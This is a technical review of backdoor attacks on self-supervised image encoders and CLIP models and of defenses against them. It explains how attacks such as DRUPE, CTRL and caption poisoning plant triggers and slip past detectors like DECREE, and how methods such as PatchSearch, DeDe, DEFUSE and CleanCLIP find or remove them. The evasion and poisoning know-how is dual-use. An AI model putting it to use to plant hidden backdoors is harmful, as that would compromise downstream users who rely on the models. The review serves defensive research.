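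The search misses CTRL because CTRL's trigger is a faint ripple across the whole image. The mask measures how much of the image the search replaces, so reproducing a ripple that changes every pixel takes a large mask, even though the total change is small. SSL-Backdoor does use a small patch, but its ASR in Feng and colleagues' test was below 10%. A backdoor that works this rarely doesn't give triggered images the similar embeddings that the search looks for.

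Poisoning attacks are strong enough to matter, and they have become stronger. In the experiments in *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023), SSL-Backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 32% to 48%. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports ASRs up to 45.9 percentage points higher than those of earlier poisoning attacks on ImageNet-100, and detectors for supervised and self-supervised models struggled to find the new attack.

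An attacker who controls the training can remove the collapse without giving up much ASR. Tao, Wang and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on DECREE, present such an attack, called DRUPE, in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. They noticed that BadEncoder's triggered images are bunched together and lie far from all clean images, and they designed DRUPE to change both.

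DRUPE moves the triggered images in among the clean ones by reducing the distance between the two groups of embeddings during training. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both groups onto many random lines and compares their positions along each line. Reducing this distance alone also squeezed the clean embeddings together, which left the triggered ones as relative outliers. DRUPE therefore divides the distance by the spread of the clean embeddings, so that shrinking everything does not lower the result.

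To spread out the triggered images, DRUPE makes 50 variants of each of three reference images by cropping and changing colours, and uses them to represent the whole target class. Training keeps the variants' embeddings close to those from a clean encoder, pushes variants of different references apart and pulls each triggered image towards its nearest variant. The triggered images can therefore move apart and still be in the target class, whereas the crude adaptive attack moved them away from the target as it pushed them away from each other.

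Across nine combinations of training and downstream datasets, the average similarity between triggered images was 0.39 with DRUPE and 0.96 with BadEncoder, compared with about 0.3 for clean images. The average attack success rate was 97.7% for DRUPE and 99.0% for BadEncoder. In a further test, DECREE detected all ten BadEncoder encoders but none of the ten DRUPE encoders.

Tao and colleagues then tested DECREE with a defender who has extra knowledge. Triggered images that the encoder maps to the same reference should still resemble one another, so a defender who knew which images these were could run DECREE on them alone. DECREE detected nine of the ten backdoored encoders when at least 80% of the images shared a reference, two at 60%, and none at 40%. But it is hard to pick the right images without knowing the trigger. Sorting clean images into three clusters, one for each reference, gave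 a detection accuracy of only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

DRUPE weakened when the user retrained the whole encoder together with the downstream classifier: its ASR on STL-10 fell from 96.7% to 48.6%. But this retraining takes a lot of compute for a large encoder and is not an option in zero-shot classification. Scanning the downstream classifier instead is unreliable. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested the classifier scanner MMBD on five traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders. MMBD's detection accuracy was 4%, and an improved version reached 60%.

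DRUPE still uses a visible patch. Feng and colleagues had found that two kinds of invisible trigger, both effective against classifiers, had an ASR of only about 10% when used in BadEncoder. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) attributes this to self-supervised training, which changes the colours of every image in ways that resemble the triggers, so the encoder can't distinguish triggered images from ordinary altered copies. The paper also describes an invisible trigger that avoids this problem. In *DSBA*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) train a generator that produces a different faint trigger for each image, and they also match the triggered embeddings to the clean ones. Every trigger that DECREE recovered from their encoders was above the 0.1 threshold. A high DECREE score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is clean, although a low score is good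 evidence of a backdoor.

### Clusters in place of labels

SSL-Cleanse, which Zheng and colleagues built to detect the CTRL and SSL-Backdoor attacks, reuses the outlier test from Neural Cleanse. Since it has no labels, it groups neighbouring embeddings and treats each group as a rough class.

The defender first has to decide how many clusters to divide the images into. SSL-Cleanse runs a standard clustering program with many numbers of clusters and scores each result by how much closer images are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. It then picks the number at which the curve of scores bends most sharply. Noise in the curve can lead to the wrong number. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, the plain method gave 20 clusters. Averaging neighbouring scores first gave exactly 100 and raised detection accuracy from about 50% to 80%.

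For each cluster, the defender then searches for a trigger that makes images from other clusters resemble images in this one. The search maximises

s(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ′)) − λ · |m|

where xᵢ is an image from the cluster and xⱼ′ is an image from another cluster with the candidate trigger on it. A second search replaces |m| with |m · Δ|, the total strength of the trigger. A ripple needs a large mask, but it is faint, so it can stand out in the second search even when the first finds nothing odd. SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder if any cluster's trigger is abnormally small by either measure, using the same anomaly index and threshold of 2 as Neural Cleanse.

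Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders. Its overall accuracy was 81.3%, with 84.2% for CTRL and 78.5% for SSL-Backdoor. By their counts, it missed 25% of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged about 12% of the clean ones. It also needs more data than DECREE. The main tests used unlabelled images equal to 10% of the training set's size, and with 5% the accuracy in one CIFAR-10 test dropped from 80% to 71%. Even so, SSL-Cleanse found many backdoors of the two kinds that DECREE misses. The evaluation did not include BadEncoder or DRUPE.

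### Unlearning a recovered trigger

Once SSL-Cleanse has found a suspicious trigger, it uses the trigger to repair the encoder. It freezes one copy of the encoder and trains another. For each clean image, it makes two randomly altered versions and, half of the time, stamps the trigger on the second. It trains the second copy to match its embedding of the second version to the frozen copy's embedding of the first. An image of a cat with the trigger must therefore get the embedding of a cat, so the trigger gradually loses its effect.

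The repair reduced the ASR from between 32% and 82%, depending on the attack, dataset and training method, to below 2% in every case. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average. The repair depends on first detecting the backdoor and recovering a trigger close enough to the real one.

A recovered trigger may be accurate enough to detect a backdoor but not to remove it. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, trained encoders backdoored by BadEncoder to ignore the triggers DECREE had recovered. The average attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 78.1%. DECREE's search accepts any small pattern that makes embeddings similar, so unlearning that pattern can leave the attacker's own trigger largely intact.

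### Copying the encoder without its backdoor

Distillation is meant to repair an encoder without first recovering the trigger. A new student network learns to imitate the suspect encoder, called the teacher, on clean images. The student is meant to pick up the useful behaviour but not the backdoor, which clean images don't activate.

In practice, distillation can also pass some of the backdoor to the student. NAD, a method for classifiers, fine-tunes the suspect network on clean data and uses the result as the teacher. Han and colleagues found that with an encoder and few images, this teacher loses part of what it had learned but keeps part of the backdoor, which then passes to the student. Even a randomly initialised student, which starts with no backdoor, still had an ASR of 69.0% when it was trained to match only the teacher's final embeddings, alongside ordinary contrastive training.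 Han and colleagues attribute this to copying the complete embedding, which also carries the backdoor.

Their method, MIMIC, also starts with a random student but adds guidance from inside the teacher. It estimates the mutual information between each layer's output A and the final embedding Z,

I(A; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is how much knowing the layer's output reduces uncertainty about the embedding. In a backdoored encoder, this quantity rose from layer to layer on clean images but stayed close to zero on triggered ones. Han and colleagues infer that the later layers hold most of the useful knowledge, and MIMIC gives layers with more mutual information a higher weight. For each layer it then computes an attention map, which records where in the image the layer responds most strongly, and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's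 maps according to these weights.

The experiments support this better than the theory does. Han and colleagues prove that mutual information with the embedding can't decrease from one layer to the next, but the proof applies to both triggered and clean images, so it doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from the backdoor. The low values on triggered images may reflect the collapse that DECREE looks for. If all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, a layer has little uncertainty to reduce. An attack like DRUPE, which keeps the embeddings spread out, might not show the same gap, and Han and colleagues tested only BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor.

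Each repair method in the comparison had 2,000 clean images, 4% of CIFAR-10's training set. The table shows averages for BadEncoder over six combinations of training and downstream datasets. MEDIC is an earlier method that also copies a network into a randomly initialized student.

| Repair | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.6% | 21.0% |
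| NAD | 71.5% | 18.7% |
| Unlearning DECREE's trigger | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| MEDIC | 65.8% | 14.0% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% |

These ASR figures count real trucks that the classifier correctly labels as trucks, so even a clean encoder scores about 10% on a task with ten equally common classes. An ASR of 8.1% therefore does not mean that a backdoor survives. On house numbers, where the target is the most common digit, Jia and colleagues measured 38% and 46% with clean encoders. Their average for clean encoders over the same six combinations is about 18%, so fine-tuning and NAD had already brought the ASR close to normal. Traffic signs are a better test of how much of the backdoor remains, because a clean encoder scores below 3% on them. With the encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR on that task was 5.0% after fine-tuning, 11.7% after NAD and 1.4% after MIMIC.

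MIMIC's larger advantage is in clean performance, although gains on one dataset inflate its average. Accuracy rose by about seven percentage points in both combinations that used house numbers, and fell by between 2.0 and 3.8 points in the other four. Fine-tuning left accuracy lower than MIMIC did in all six.

MIMIC reduced the average ASR of SSL-Backdoor from 50.7% to 9.8%. Han and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that trains the encoder to show similar mutual information on clean and triggered images. This attack was weaker, with an ASR of 33.3% before defense, and MIMIC lowered that to 11.9%. MIMIC still reduced the ASR when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

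MIMIC does not need a recovered trigger, so a defender could apply it to every downloaded encoder without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy clean encoders lose, and the evidence on that is doubtful. Han and colleagues report losses of 3.1 points on STL-10 and 1.1 points on traffic signs. But on all three tasks, the accuracies they report for treated clean encoders match those for treated backdoored encoders to two decimal places, so the figures may not come from a separate experiment.

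## How can poisoned images and triggered inputs be spotted without labels?

Besides scanning a finished encoder, as DECREE and SSL-Cleanse do, a defender can filter the training data or check inputs as they arrive. Without labels to show that an image is in the wrong class, both approaches need another sign that its embedding doesn't match its content.

### How a pasted patch poisons training

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the SSL-Backdoor attack. The attacker picks a target category, such as Rottweilers, pastes the same small patch on some photographs of Rottweilers, and leaves them where a developer will collect them.

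One random crop of a poisoned photograph of a Rottweiler may show mostly the dog and another mostly the trigger patch, and training makes the two crops' embeddings more similar. After training on hundreds of such photographs, the encoder embeds the patch close to Rottweilers, so a downstream classifier will classify an image of a teapot with the patch as a Rottweiler.

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, measured the attack on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images. They pasted a patch covering 5% of the image on half the pictures in the target category, about 650 images or 0.5% of the data. They trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on this data with the contrastive method MoCo-v3. The downstream classifier assigned 34.5% of triggered images from other classes to the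 target category. Poisoning the whole category, or 1% of the data, raised this attack success rate to 51.2%.

The target doesn't have to be one of the dataset's own classes. In another test, the researchers added 700 patched photographs of one dish to ImageNet-100 and used the encoder to classify 101 kinds of food. Averaged over four target dishes, the classifier mistook 63% of triggered pictures of other foods for the target.

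### PatchSearch

Tejankar and colleagues' defense, PatchSearch, tests whether a small piece of one image can change how an encoder groups other images. It first trains the encoder on the suspect data and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. As in SSL-Cleanse, the clusters serve as labels, and an image's similarity to each cluster centre replaces a classifier's score for each class.

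PatchSearch next uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's score. It applies Grad-CAM to the image's score for its own cluster and cuts out the hottest square, 60 pixels wide by default. This square should contain the trigger if the image is poisoned, while in a clean photograph of a Rottweiler it might contain the dog's face.

PatchSearch then pastes the square on 1,000 other images. The source image's poison score is the number of these that move to the cluster the square came from. A trigger should move many images, whereas a dog's face pasted in the corner of a street scene should seldom move the scene to another cluster. The test images are those closest to their own cluster centres, which are the hardest to move, and they don't all have to be clean.

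Scoring every image would waste computation when only one in 200 is poisoned, so PatchSearch scores two random images per cluster. It ranks the clusters by the higher of their two scores, drops the lowest quarter and repeats the process with the rest until none are left. It scores 2,000 images in the first round, 1,500 in the second and about 8,000 in total, or 6% of the data. Because poisoned images tend to cluster together, later rounds focus on the clusters most likely to contain them.

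The final step is to train a poison classifier, a small network that recognises the trigger directly. PatchSearch pastes the 20 highest-scoring squares at random positions on training images to create poisoned examples. The original images serve as clean examples, except for the 10% that look most suspicious. The classifier then checks the whole dataset, and the developer deletes every image it flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

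At the 0.5% poisoning rate, the classifier flagged 98.8% of the poisoned images and removed 1,567 images on average. About 640 of these were poisoned, so the developer lost roughly 925 clean images, or 0.7% of the dataset. With BYOL, another self-supervised method, it removed 1,115 images, of which about 480 were clean. At the 1% rate it removed 2,368, including about 1,080 clean ones. The reported precision, the share of removed images that really were poisoned, was between 48% and 60%. (It is an average over ten target categories and implies slightly smaller losses than these totals do.)

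Losing 1% of the clean images hardly affects the encoder. At the 1% poisoning rate, accuracy on triggered images rose from 38.2% to 63.7%, compared with 64.6% for an encoder trained on clean data. These figures come from the paper's abstract and differ slightly from its detailed results, shown below.

| Training data and defense | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
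| Clean data, no defense | 70.5% | 64.7% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned, no defense | 70.7% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| Poisoned, i-CutMix | 75.5% | 70.2% | 8.8% |
| Poisoned, PatchSearch | 70.1% | 63.7% | 1.5% |
| Poisoned, both | 75.0% | 74.0% | 0.8% |

A developer doesn't know in advance whether a dataset is poisoned, so a defense's effect on clean data matters too. PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images from a clean dataset, or 5% of it, which is more than it removed from poisoned data. It always treats the 20 highest-scoring squares as examples of poison, and in a clean dataset these are ordinary image parts that many other pictures may contain. Even so, accuracy on images with a patch fell only from 64.6% to 63.2%. The search took an hour and a half, compared with 16 hours for training the encoder, but the developer also has to train an encoder twice.

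PatchSearch works only if the attack succeeds on the encoder used for the search. On a small network trained with MoCo-v2, the attack success rate was just 14.2%, and only about half of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. The researchers solved this by cleaning the data with the vision transformer, on which the attack is stronger, and then training the small network on the remaining images.

### Mixing images during training

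i-CutMix, also in the table, is a much simpler defense. During training, it pastes a random piece of one image onto another and trains the encoder to match the composite to both originals, in proportion to the area each occupies. This cut the ASR from 51.2% to 8.8% and raised accuracy on clean images by about five percentage points, though by only half a point with BYOL.

Tejankar and colleagues tested which part of the method matters, using Rottweilers as the target. The classifier mistook 1,412 of 4,950 triggered images for Rottweilers without i-CutMix, and 268 with it. Pasting black boxes or random noise instead of pieces of real images had almost no effect, with 1,333 and 1,480 mistakes respectively. Pieces of real images probably work better because they contain misleading content, so the encoder has to consider the whole picture instead of relying on one small region.

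PatchSearch lowers the ASR further and identifies the poisoned images, which may help the developer trace their source. i-CutMix improves clean accuracy and weakens any poison that the filter misses, so there is little reason not to use both.

### When the trigger is not a patch

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the image. CTRL's ripple covers the whole image, so a 60-pixel square contains only part of it, and pasting that square onto another image may not move that image to a different cluster. i-CutMix will probably help less too, since the encoder can detect the ripple while using the whole image. Li and colleagues' density filter doesn't assume a patch, but it discards more clean images when removing most of the poison.

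*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) retested PatchSearch on data with 1% of the images poisoned, allowing it to remove at most 10% of the data. PatchSearch found 98.3% of the SSL-Backdoor images, but only 17.8% of those from BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP that uses specially computed noise as its trigger. Removing images at random would have found 10%. PatchSearch also found just 26.9% of the images from CLIP-Backdoor, which pairs patched images with the attacker's captions, so it can fail even when the trigger is a patch. For CLIP, a defender can also use the captions, which PatchSearch ignores.

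### Rebuilding an image from its embedding

At run time, the defender can check whether each input's embedding matches the image's content. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) does this without extra data or training by gradually covering more of the image. According to the paper, a clean image's embedding changes smoothly, whereas a triggered image's embedding changes abruptly once the cover hides the trigger.

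Other methods train a network to reconstruct images from their embeddings. If a trigger gives a photograph of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the reconstruction should look something like an aeroplane, which won't match the cat. Clean inputs should match their reconstructions more closely.

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, train such a decoder for each suspect encoder. An embedding leaves out much of an image's detail, so the decoder also receives a few small pieces of the original. During training, a mask hides 90% of the image, and the decoder learns to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original. At run time the mask hides 99%, so the output depends more on the embedding. If f is the suspect encoder, h the decoder and v the visible pieces of image x, the score is

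ℓ(x) = ‖x − h(f(x), v)‖²

DeDe flags an input whose score is more than 1.5 times the average error during training. The decoder can learn from public images or from a sample of the encoder's own training data, even if up to 1% of it is poisoned. Training on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes on one graphics card.

On a test set in which half the images were triggered, DeDe had an AUROC of 0.98 against BadEncoder and 0.91 against CTRL. Its AUROC was 0.997 against DRUPE, which DECREE misses. DRUPE hides triggered images among clean ones in the embedding space, but DeDe can still detect them because each embedding still represents the wrong object.

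When triggers are rare, DeDe can flag more clean images than triggered ones. In a second test, 100 of 10,000 images were triggered. Against DRUPE, DeDe had a true positive rate of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 3.1%, so it caught about 98 triggered images and also flagged about 307 clean ones. Against CTRL, it caught 90 and flagged about 1,900 clean images. Hou and colleagues also adjusted DeDe specifically for CTRL, whose triggered embeddings lie far from those of ordinary images. They showed the decoder more of each image and added embeddings of random noise to its training. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect wouldn't know to make these changes.

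Another weakness of DeDe is that its decoder can rely on the visible pieces of the image and largely ignore the embedding, as Chen and colleagues found. In a test on traffic signs, shrinking the trigger to a width of 4 pixels made the reconstructions of triggered images closely resemble the originals. DeDe's AUROC fell to 0.82, while the backdoor still had an ASR of 96%.

### Comparing content instead of pixels

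DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues' own method, adapts Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model that already produces realistic pictures, to take an embedding instead of a prompt. The generator receives no pieces of the original image. A small added layer converts the embedding into four tokens, which the model uses like the words of a prompt. Training adjusts this layer and part of the model's cross-attention, the mechanism through which a prompt guides the image.

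The generated picture might show the right kind of dog in a different pose, so comparing it with the input pixel by pixel would be misleading. DEFUSE instead compares the embeddings of the two pictures from a second encoder, DINOv2, which the defender trusts. If φ is this encoder, x̂ the generated picture and s cosine similarity, the score is

s(φ(x), φ(x̂))

A low score suggests a trigger. Against CLIP-Backdoor, this comparison had an AUROC of 0.997, while a pixel comparison of the same pictures had 0.735. For CTRL, the AUROCs were 0.902 and 0.605.

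The table compares DeDe's original results with Chen and colleagues' tests of both methods. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all true positive rates. The precision figures imply that about half the test images were triggered, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.5.

| Attack | DeDe's AUROC, Hou and colleagues | DeDe's AUPRC, Chen and colleagues | DEFUSE's AUPRC |
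|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | Not tested | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CLIP-Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

AUROC and AUPRC are different measures, but a detector with an AUROC close to 1 on a balanced test should also have a high AUPRC. Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to their use of images 224 pixels wide, which its decoder reconstructs badly. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues report using the same size for CLIP, and DeDe made no errors there against CLIP-Backdoor. The gap may come from differences in how the two teams trained the encoders or the decoder, and an independent test would be useful.

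DEFUSE performs more consistently but raises many false alarms. Against CTRL, it caught 75.5% of triggered images with a precision of 77.0%. If half the images were triggered, it wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean ones. The same calculation gives about 15% against DRUPE and 8% against CLIP-Backdoor. A public service could hardly refuse so many honest users, although it could check flagged inputs more closely. DEFUSE must also generate an image for every input, which takes about 20 denoising steps.

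When Chen and colleagues used DEFUSE to filter training data with 1% poison, it found only 43.8% of the SSL-Backdoor images, and the ASR only fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. Adding a poison classifier like the one in PatchSearch raised the share found to 99.8% and cut the ASR to 0.1%. They say this classifier needs 10,000 clean images, which a developer may not have.

An adaptive attack that adds faint noise to each triggered image to make the reconstruction match it better lowered DEFUSE's AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to each input before the check brought the AUROC back up to 0.90, but the attacker in this test hadn't prepared for that step.

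### Comparing several encoders

A defender who already trusts DINOv2 may not need to generate a picture. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the suspect encoder's embedding with those of trusted reference encoders. The name comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If the suspect encoder embeds a picture as a truck while the reference encoders embed it as a cat, the picture may contain a trigger.

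The embeddings can't be compared number by number, because each encoder has its own coordinates. The defense therefore trains a further network that converts the suspect embedding into a vector h and the K reference embeddings into vectors h₁ to h_K of the same length. The energy score E measures their disagreement:

−E = α · (1/K) · [s(h, h₁) + … + s(h, h_K)] + β

Training determines α and β, with α always positive, so more similar vectors give a lower energy. In matched examples, all the embeddings come from the same clean image. In mismatched ones, the network might receive the suspect encoder's embedding of a cat with the references' embeddings of a bridge. The network learns to give matched examples low energy and mismatched ones high energy, without seeing any triggered images. At run time, the defender flags inputs with high energy.

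Chen and colleagues prove that this should work for mismatched images. Let S be the suspect embedding and R the reference embeddings. Their ideal energy is −log p(S | R), apart from a term that depends only on R, so it is high when S is unlikely given R. For matched examples, its average is the conditional entropy H(S | R), the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. For mismatched examples, S is independent of R and the average is H(S) + D, where D is a measure of difference between probability distributions that can't be negative. Subtracting gives

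average mismatched energy − average matched energy = H(S) − H(S | R) + D ≥ I(S; R)

Here I(S; R) is mutual information, as in MIMIC. The more the references reveal about the suspect embedding, the larger the guaranteed gap.

A second result uses the average gap to bound a trained network's error rates. Suppose the network's gap is γ and its scores spread around their averages no more widely than a bell curve with standard deviation κ. A threshold halfway between the averages then gives a false positive rate and a miss rate of at most exp(−γ²/8κ²) each. This bound is about 1.1% when the gap is six times κ and 13.5% when it is four times κ.

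Neither result covers triggers. The proof forms mismatched examples from two randomly chosen images, whereas an attacker chooses both the target and the image that carries the trigger. The proof makes detection plausible when a cat image has the embedding of a truck, since that is quite like a random mismatch. But an average over random pairs is little evidence about a van image with the embedding of a truck, which may fit the references fairly well. The trigger might also produce an embedding unlike that of any clean image, and the network's training doesn't guarantee what energy it would assign to such an embedding.

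With DINOv2 and SigLIP2, another image-text model, as references, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.94 over seven attacks on image-only encoders, with individual results from 0.84 to 1.00. Beatrix, an older detector, did slightly better on these attacks, with an average of 0.97. On two attacks on CLIP, however, Beatrix averaged 0.59 and the energy score 0.95.

The method can also repair a suspect embedding instead of rejecting the input. A second version of the network learns to remove noise from the suspect encoder's embeddings, using the references as a guide. At run time, it moves the embedding of a triggered input towards one that is consistent with the references. Across the same seven attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%.

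### What if a reference encoder has a backdoor too?

All of this assumes that the references are clean. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption by letting an attacker compromise some or all of four references (DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec). The table shows the results after repair, with ranges where several combinations of compromised references fit the same description.

| Compromised references | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
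|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Any one except SigLIP2 | 58.9–59.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Any two except SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8% | 0.0–0.5% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 4.1–7.3% | 46.2–78.2% |
| All three except SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 0.3–0.4% | 67.9–96.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The network's repair evidently relies on SigLIP2 much more than on the other references, so it isn't a majority vote. With three of the four references compromised, the ASR was 3.9% as long as SigLIP2 was clean, but compromising SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7%. Adding references therefore gives less protection than one would expect from their number. The standard version has only two, including SigLIP2. This test measured only repair, so it doesn't show how much a compromised reference would weaken detection.

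An attacker may be able to compromise several reference encoders without breaking into several organisations, because the same poisoned pictures from the public web could end up in more than one encoder's training set. The encoders might then share a backdoor and give the same wrong answer. DEFUSE has a similar weakness because it relies on DINOv2 to compare pictures. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that DEFUSE still worked when about 3% of the images used to adapt its generator were poisoned, but they didn't test it with a backdoored DINOv2.

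A defender who is confident that a reference encoder is clean could just use it instead of the suspect one. Checking or repairing the suspect encoder's embeddings makes more sense when that encoder does something the references can't, or when a company has built many downstream classifiers on it and would have to retrain them all to switch.

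## How can CLIP-style models be kept clean or repaired?

An attacker who poisons unlabelled images has to start with pictures of the target class. CLIP also learns from captions, so an attacker can paste a trigger on any picture and name the target class in the caption. A developer can try to keep the model from learning these false matches during training. Anyone who downloads a finished model has to repair it instead, usually by training it further on clean image-caption pairs. Newer attacks are designed to survive this repair.

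### How a few hundred captions plant a backdoor

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. To make "basketball" the target, for example, the attacker collects captions containing the word and attaches them to unrelated pictures with a checkerboard patch in the corner, covering about 0.5% of each picture. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its caption. Because the poisoned pictures have only the patch in common, the image encoder learns to embed any picture with the patch near captions about basketball.

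The captions on the poisoned pictures need to vary, because training can match a picture to its caption by moving either embedding. If every poisoned picture had the same caption, training could move that caption's embedding and leave the image encoder clean. With many different captions about basketball, it is easier to move the picture embeddings.

With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack success rate in zero-shot classification was about 50%. Comparable attacks on classifiers that leave the labels correct poison about 1% of the data, according to Carlini and Terzis. Attacks meant to make CLIP misclassify one particular image succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs. A larger dataset gave little protection, since 300 poisoned pairs produced about as strong a backdoor in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000, judging by how similar the embeddings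 of triggered images became.

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) reached an ASR of 95.3% with 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million. They used poisoned captions of the form "a photo of a banana", like the sentences used in zero-shot classification, and trained for 64 passes through the data. Carlini and Terzis took their captions from the dataset and trained for 30 passes. Either difference could explain the higher ASR in *CleanCLIP*.

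### Preventing the false match during training

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) presents RoCLIP, a training method that relies on poisoned image-caption pairs being slow to become similar. Early in training, an image and its caption become similar quickly if many other pairs show and describe the same kind of thing, which is not the case for a picture of a deer with a caption about trucks.

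RoCLIP keeps a large, changing pool of random captions. Every few passes through the data, it trains the model to match each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own caption. A picture of a cat is usually matched with another caption about a cat. In one test with 15 pictures of a deer poisoned with truck captions, most were matched with captions about something other than trucks, which breaks the false association. The other passes use ordinary CLIP training to preserve accuracy.

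Yang and colleagues report that RoCLIP reduced the ASR of backdoors to 0% with similar zero-shot accuracy. But *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) lists results showing a substantial drop in accuracy for a model trained with a million pairs. RoCLIP cut the ASR from 78% to 0%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, fell from 9.6% to 6.6%.

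RoCLIP still trains on the poisoned pairs in its ordinary passes. In *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman found that one ordinary pass can make poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones. Their second method, SafeCLIP, therefore tries to keep poisoned pairs out of image-text matching from the start.

For the first five passes over the data, SafeCLIP trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. If a poisoned pair combines a picture of a cat with a caption about planes, the picture should end up near other cat pictures and the caption near other captions about planes. SafeCLIP matches each picture with its nearest neighbour in a random pool, instead of with an altered copy of itself, to stop pictures with the trigger patch from forming a separate group. It then makes one pass with the standard CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual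 learning rate. This brings the main groups of images and captions together but leaves the image and caption in most poisoned pairs far apart.

SafeCLIP next fits two bell curves to the similarities between images and captions, and puts the high-similarity pairs in a safe set. It applies the CLIP loss only to this set, and continues to train on the images and captions of the remaining pairs separately from each other. The safe set grows as training proceeds. Yang and colleagues report that, at poisoning rates of up to 0.15%, this reduced the ASR of several backdoors from as much as 100% to 0% without harming accuracy.

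In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue that SafeCLIP reduces accuracy too much to be practical. Their models trained with it had a zero-shot accuracy of only 15% to 21%, compared with almost 60% for OpenAI's. However, Bansal and colleagues measured about 19% for ordinary CLIP models trained from scratch on 3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, less than 1% as many as OpenAI used. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the small training set, and such tests can't show how much SafeCLIP would reduce accuracy at full scale.

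### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues' method, CleanCLIP, repairs a finished model with clean captioned images. Its loss extends the one that CLIP already uses. For two matched lists of N embeddings, A and B, the contrastive loss is

ℓ(A, B) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log [ exp(Aⱼ · Bⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(Aⱼ · Bₖ / τ) ]

It is low when each embedding in A is closer to its own partner in B than to the others, and τ controls how sharply it penalises near misses. Let I and T be the embeddings of a batch of images and their captions, and Ĩ and T̃ those of altered copies of the same images and captions. CleanCLIP minimises

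λ₁ · ½ [ℓ(I, T) + ℓ(T, I)] + λ₂ · ½ [ℓ(I, Ĩ) + ℓ(T, T̃)]

The first bracket is CLIP's ordinary loss, which matches images with captions. The second compares images only with images and captions only with captions.

Fine-tuning on clean data with the ordinary loss alone does little against a backdoor, because the data contains no triggers and so training does not directly change how the encoder embeds them. A backdoored encoder embeds a triggered picture based almost entirely on the trigger. Bansal and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between a picture and its triggered copy was 0.80 in a clean CLIP model but 0.19 in a backdoored one. The second bracket in CleanCLIP's loss trains the encoder to represent a picture by its general content, without using captions, which should weaken the link between the trigger patch and the target caption. After CleanCLIP, the similarity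 rose to about 0.72.

The table shows the effect of each part on a model trained with 1,500 patched pictures and then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs.

| Loss used in fine-tuning | Zero-shot accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.1% | 99.9% |
| Image-text only | 18.5% | 99.8% |
| Within images and within text only | 13.1% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1% | 10.5% |

Fine-tuning without the image-text part of the loss removes the backdoor but also damages the match between pictures and captions that zero-shot classification depends on. Clean data is also essential. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the poisoned data with the combined loss, the attack success rate was still 90.7%.

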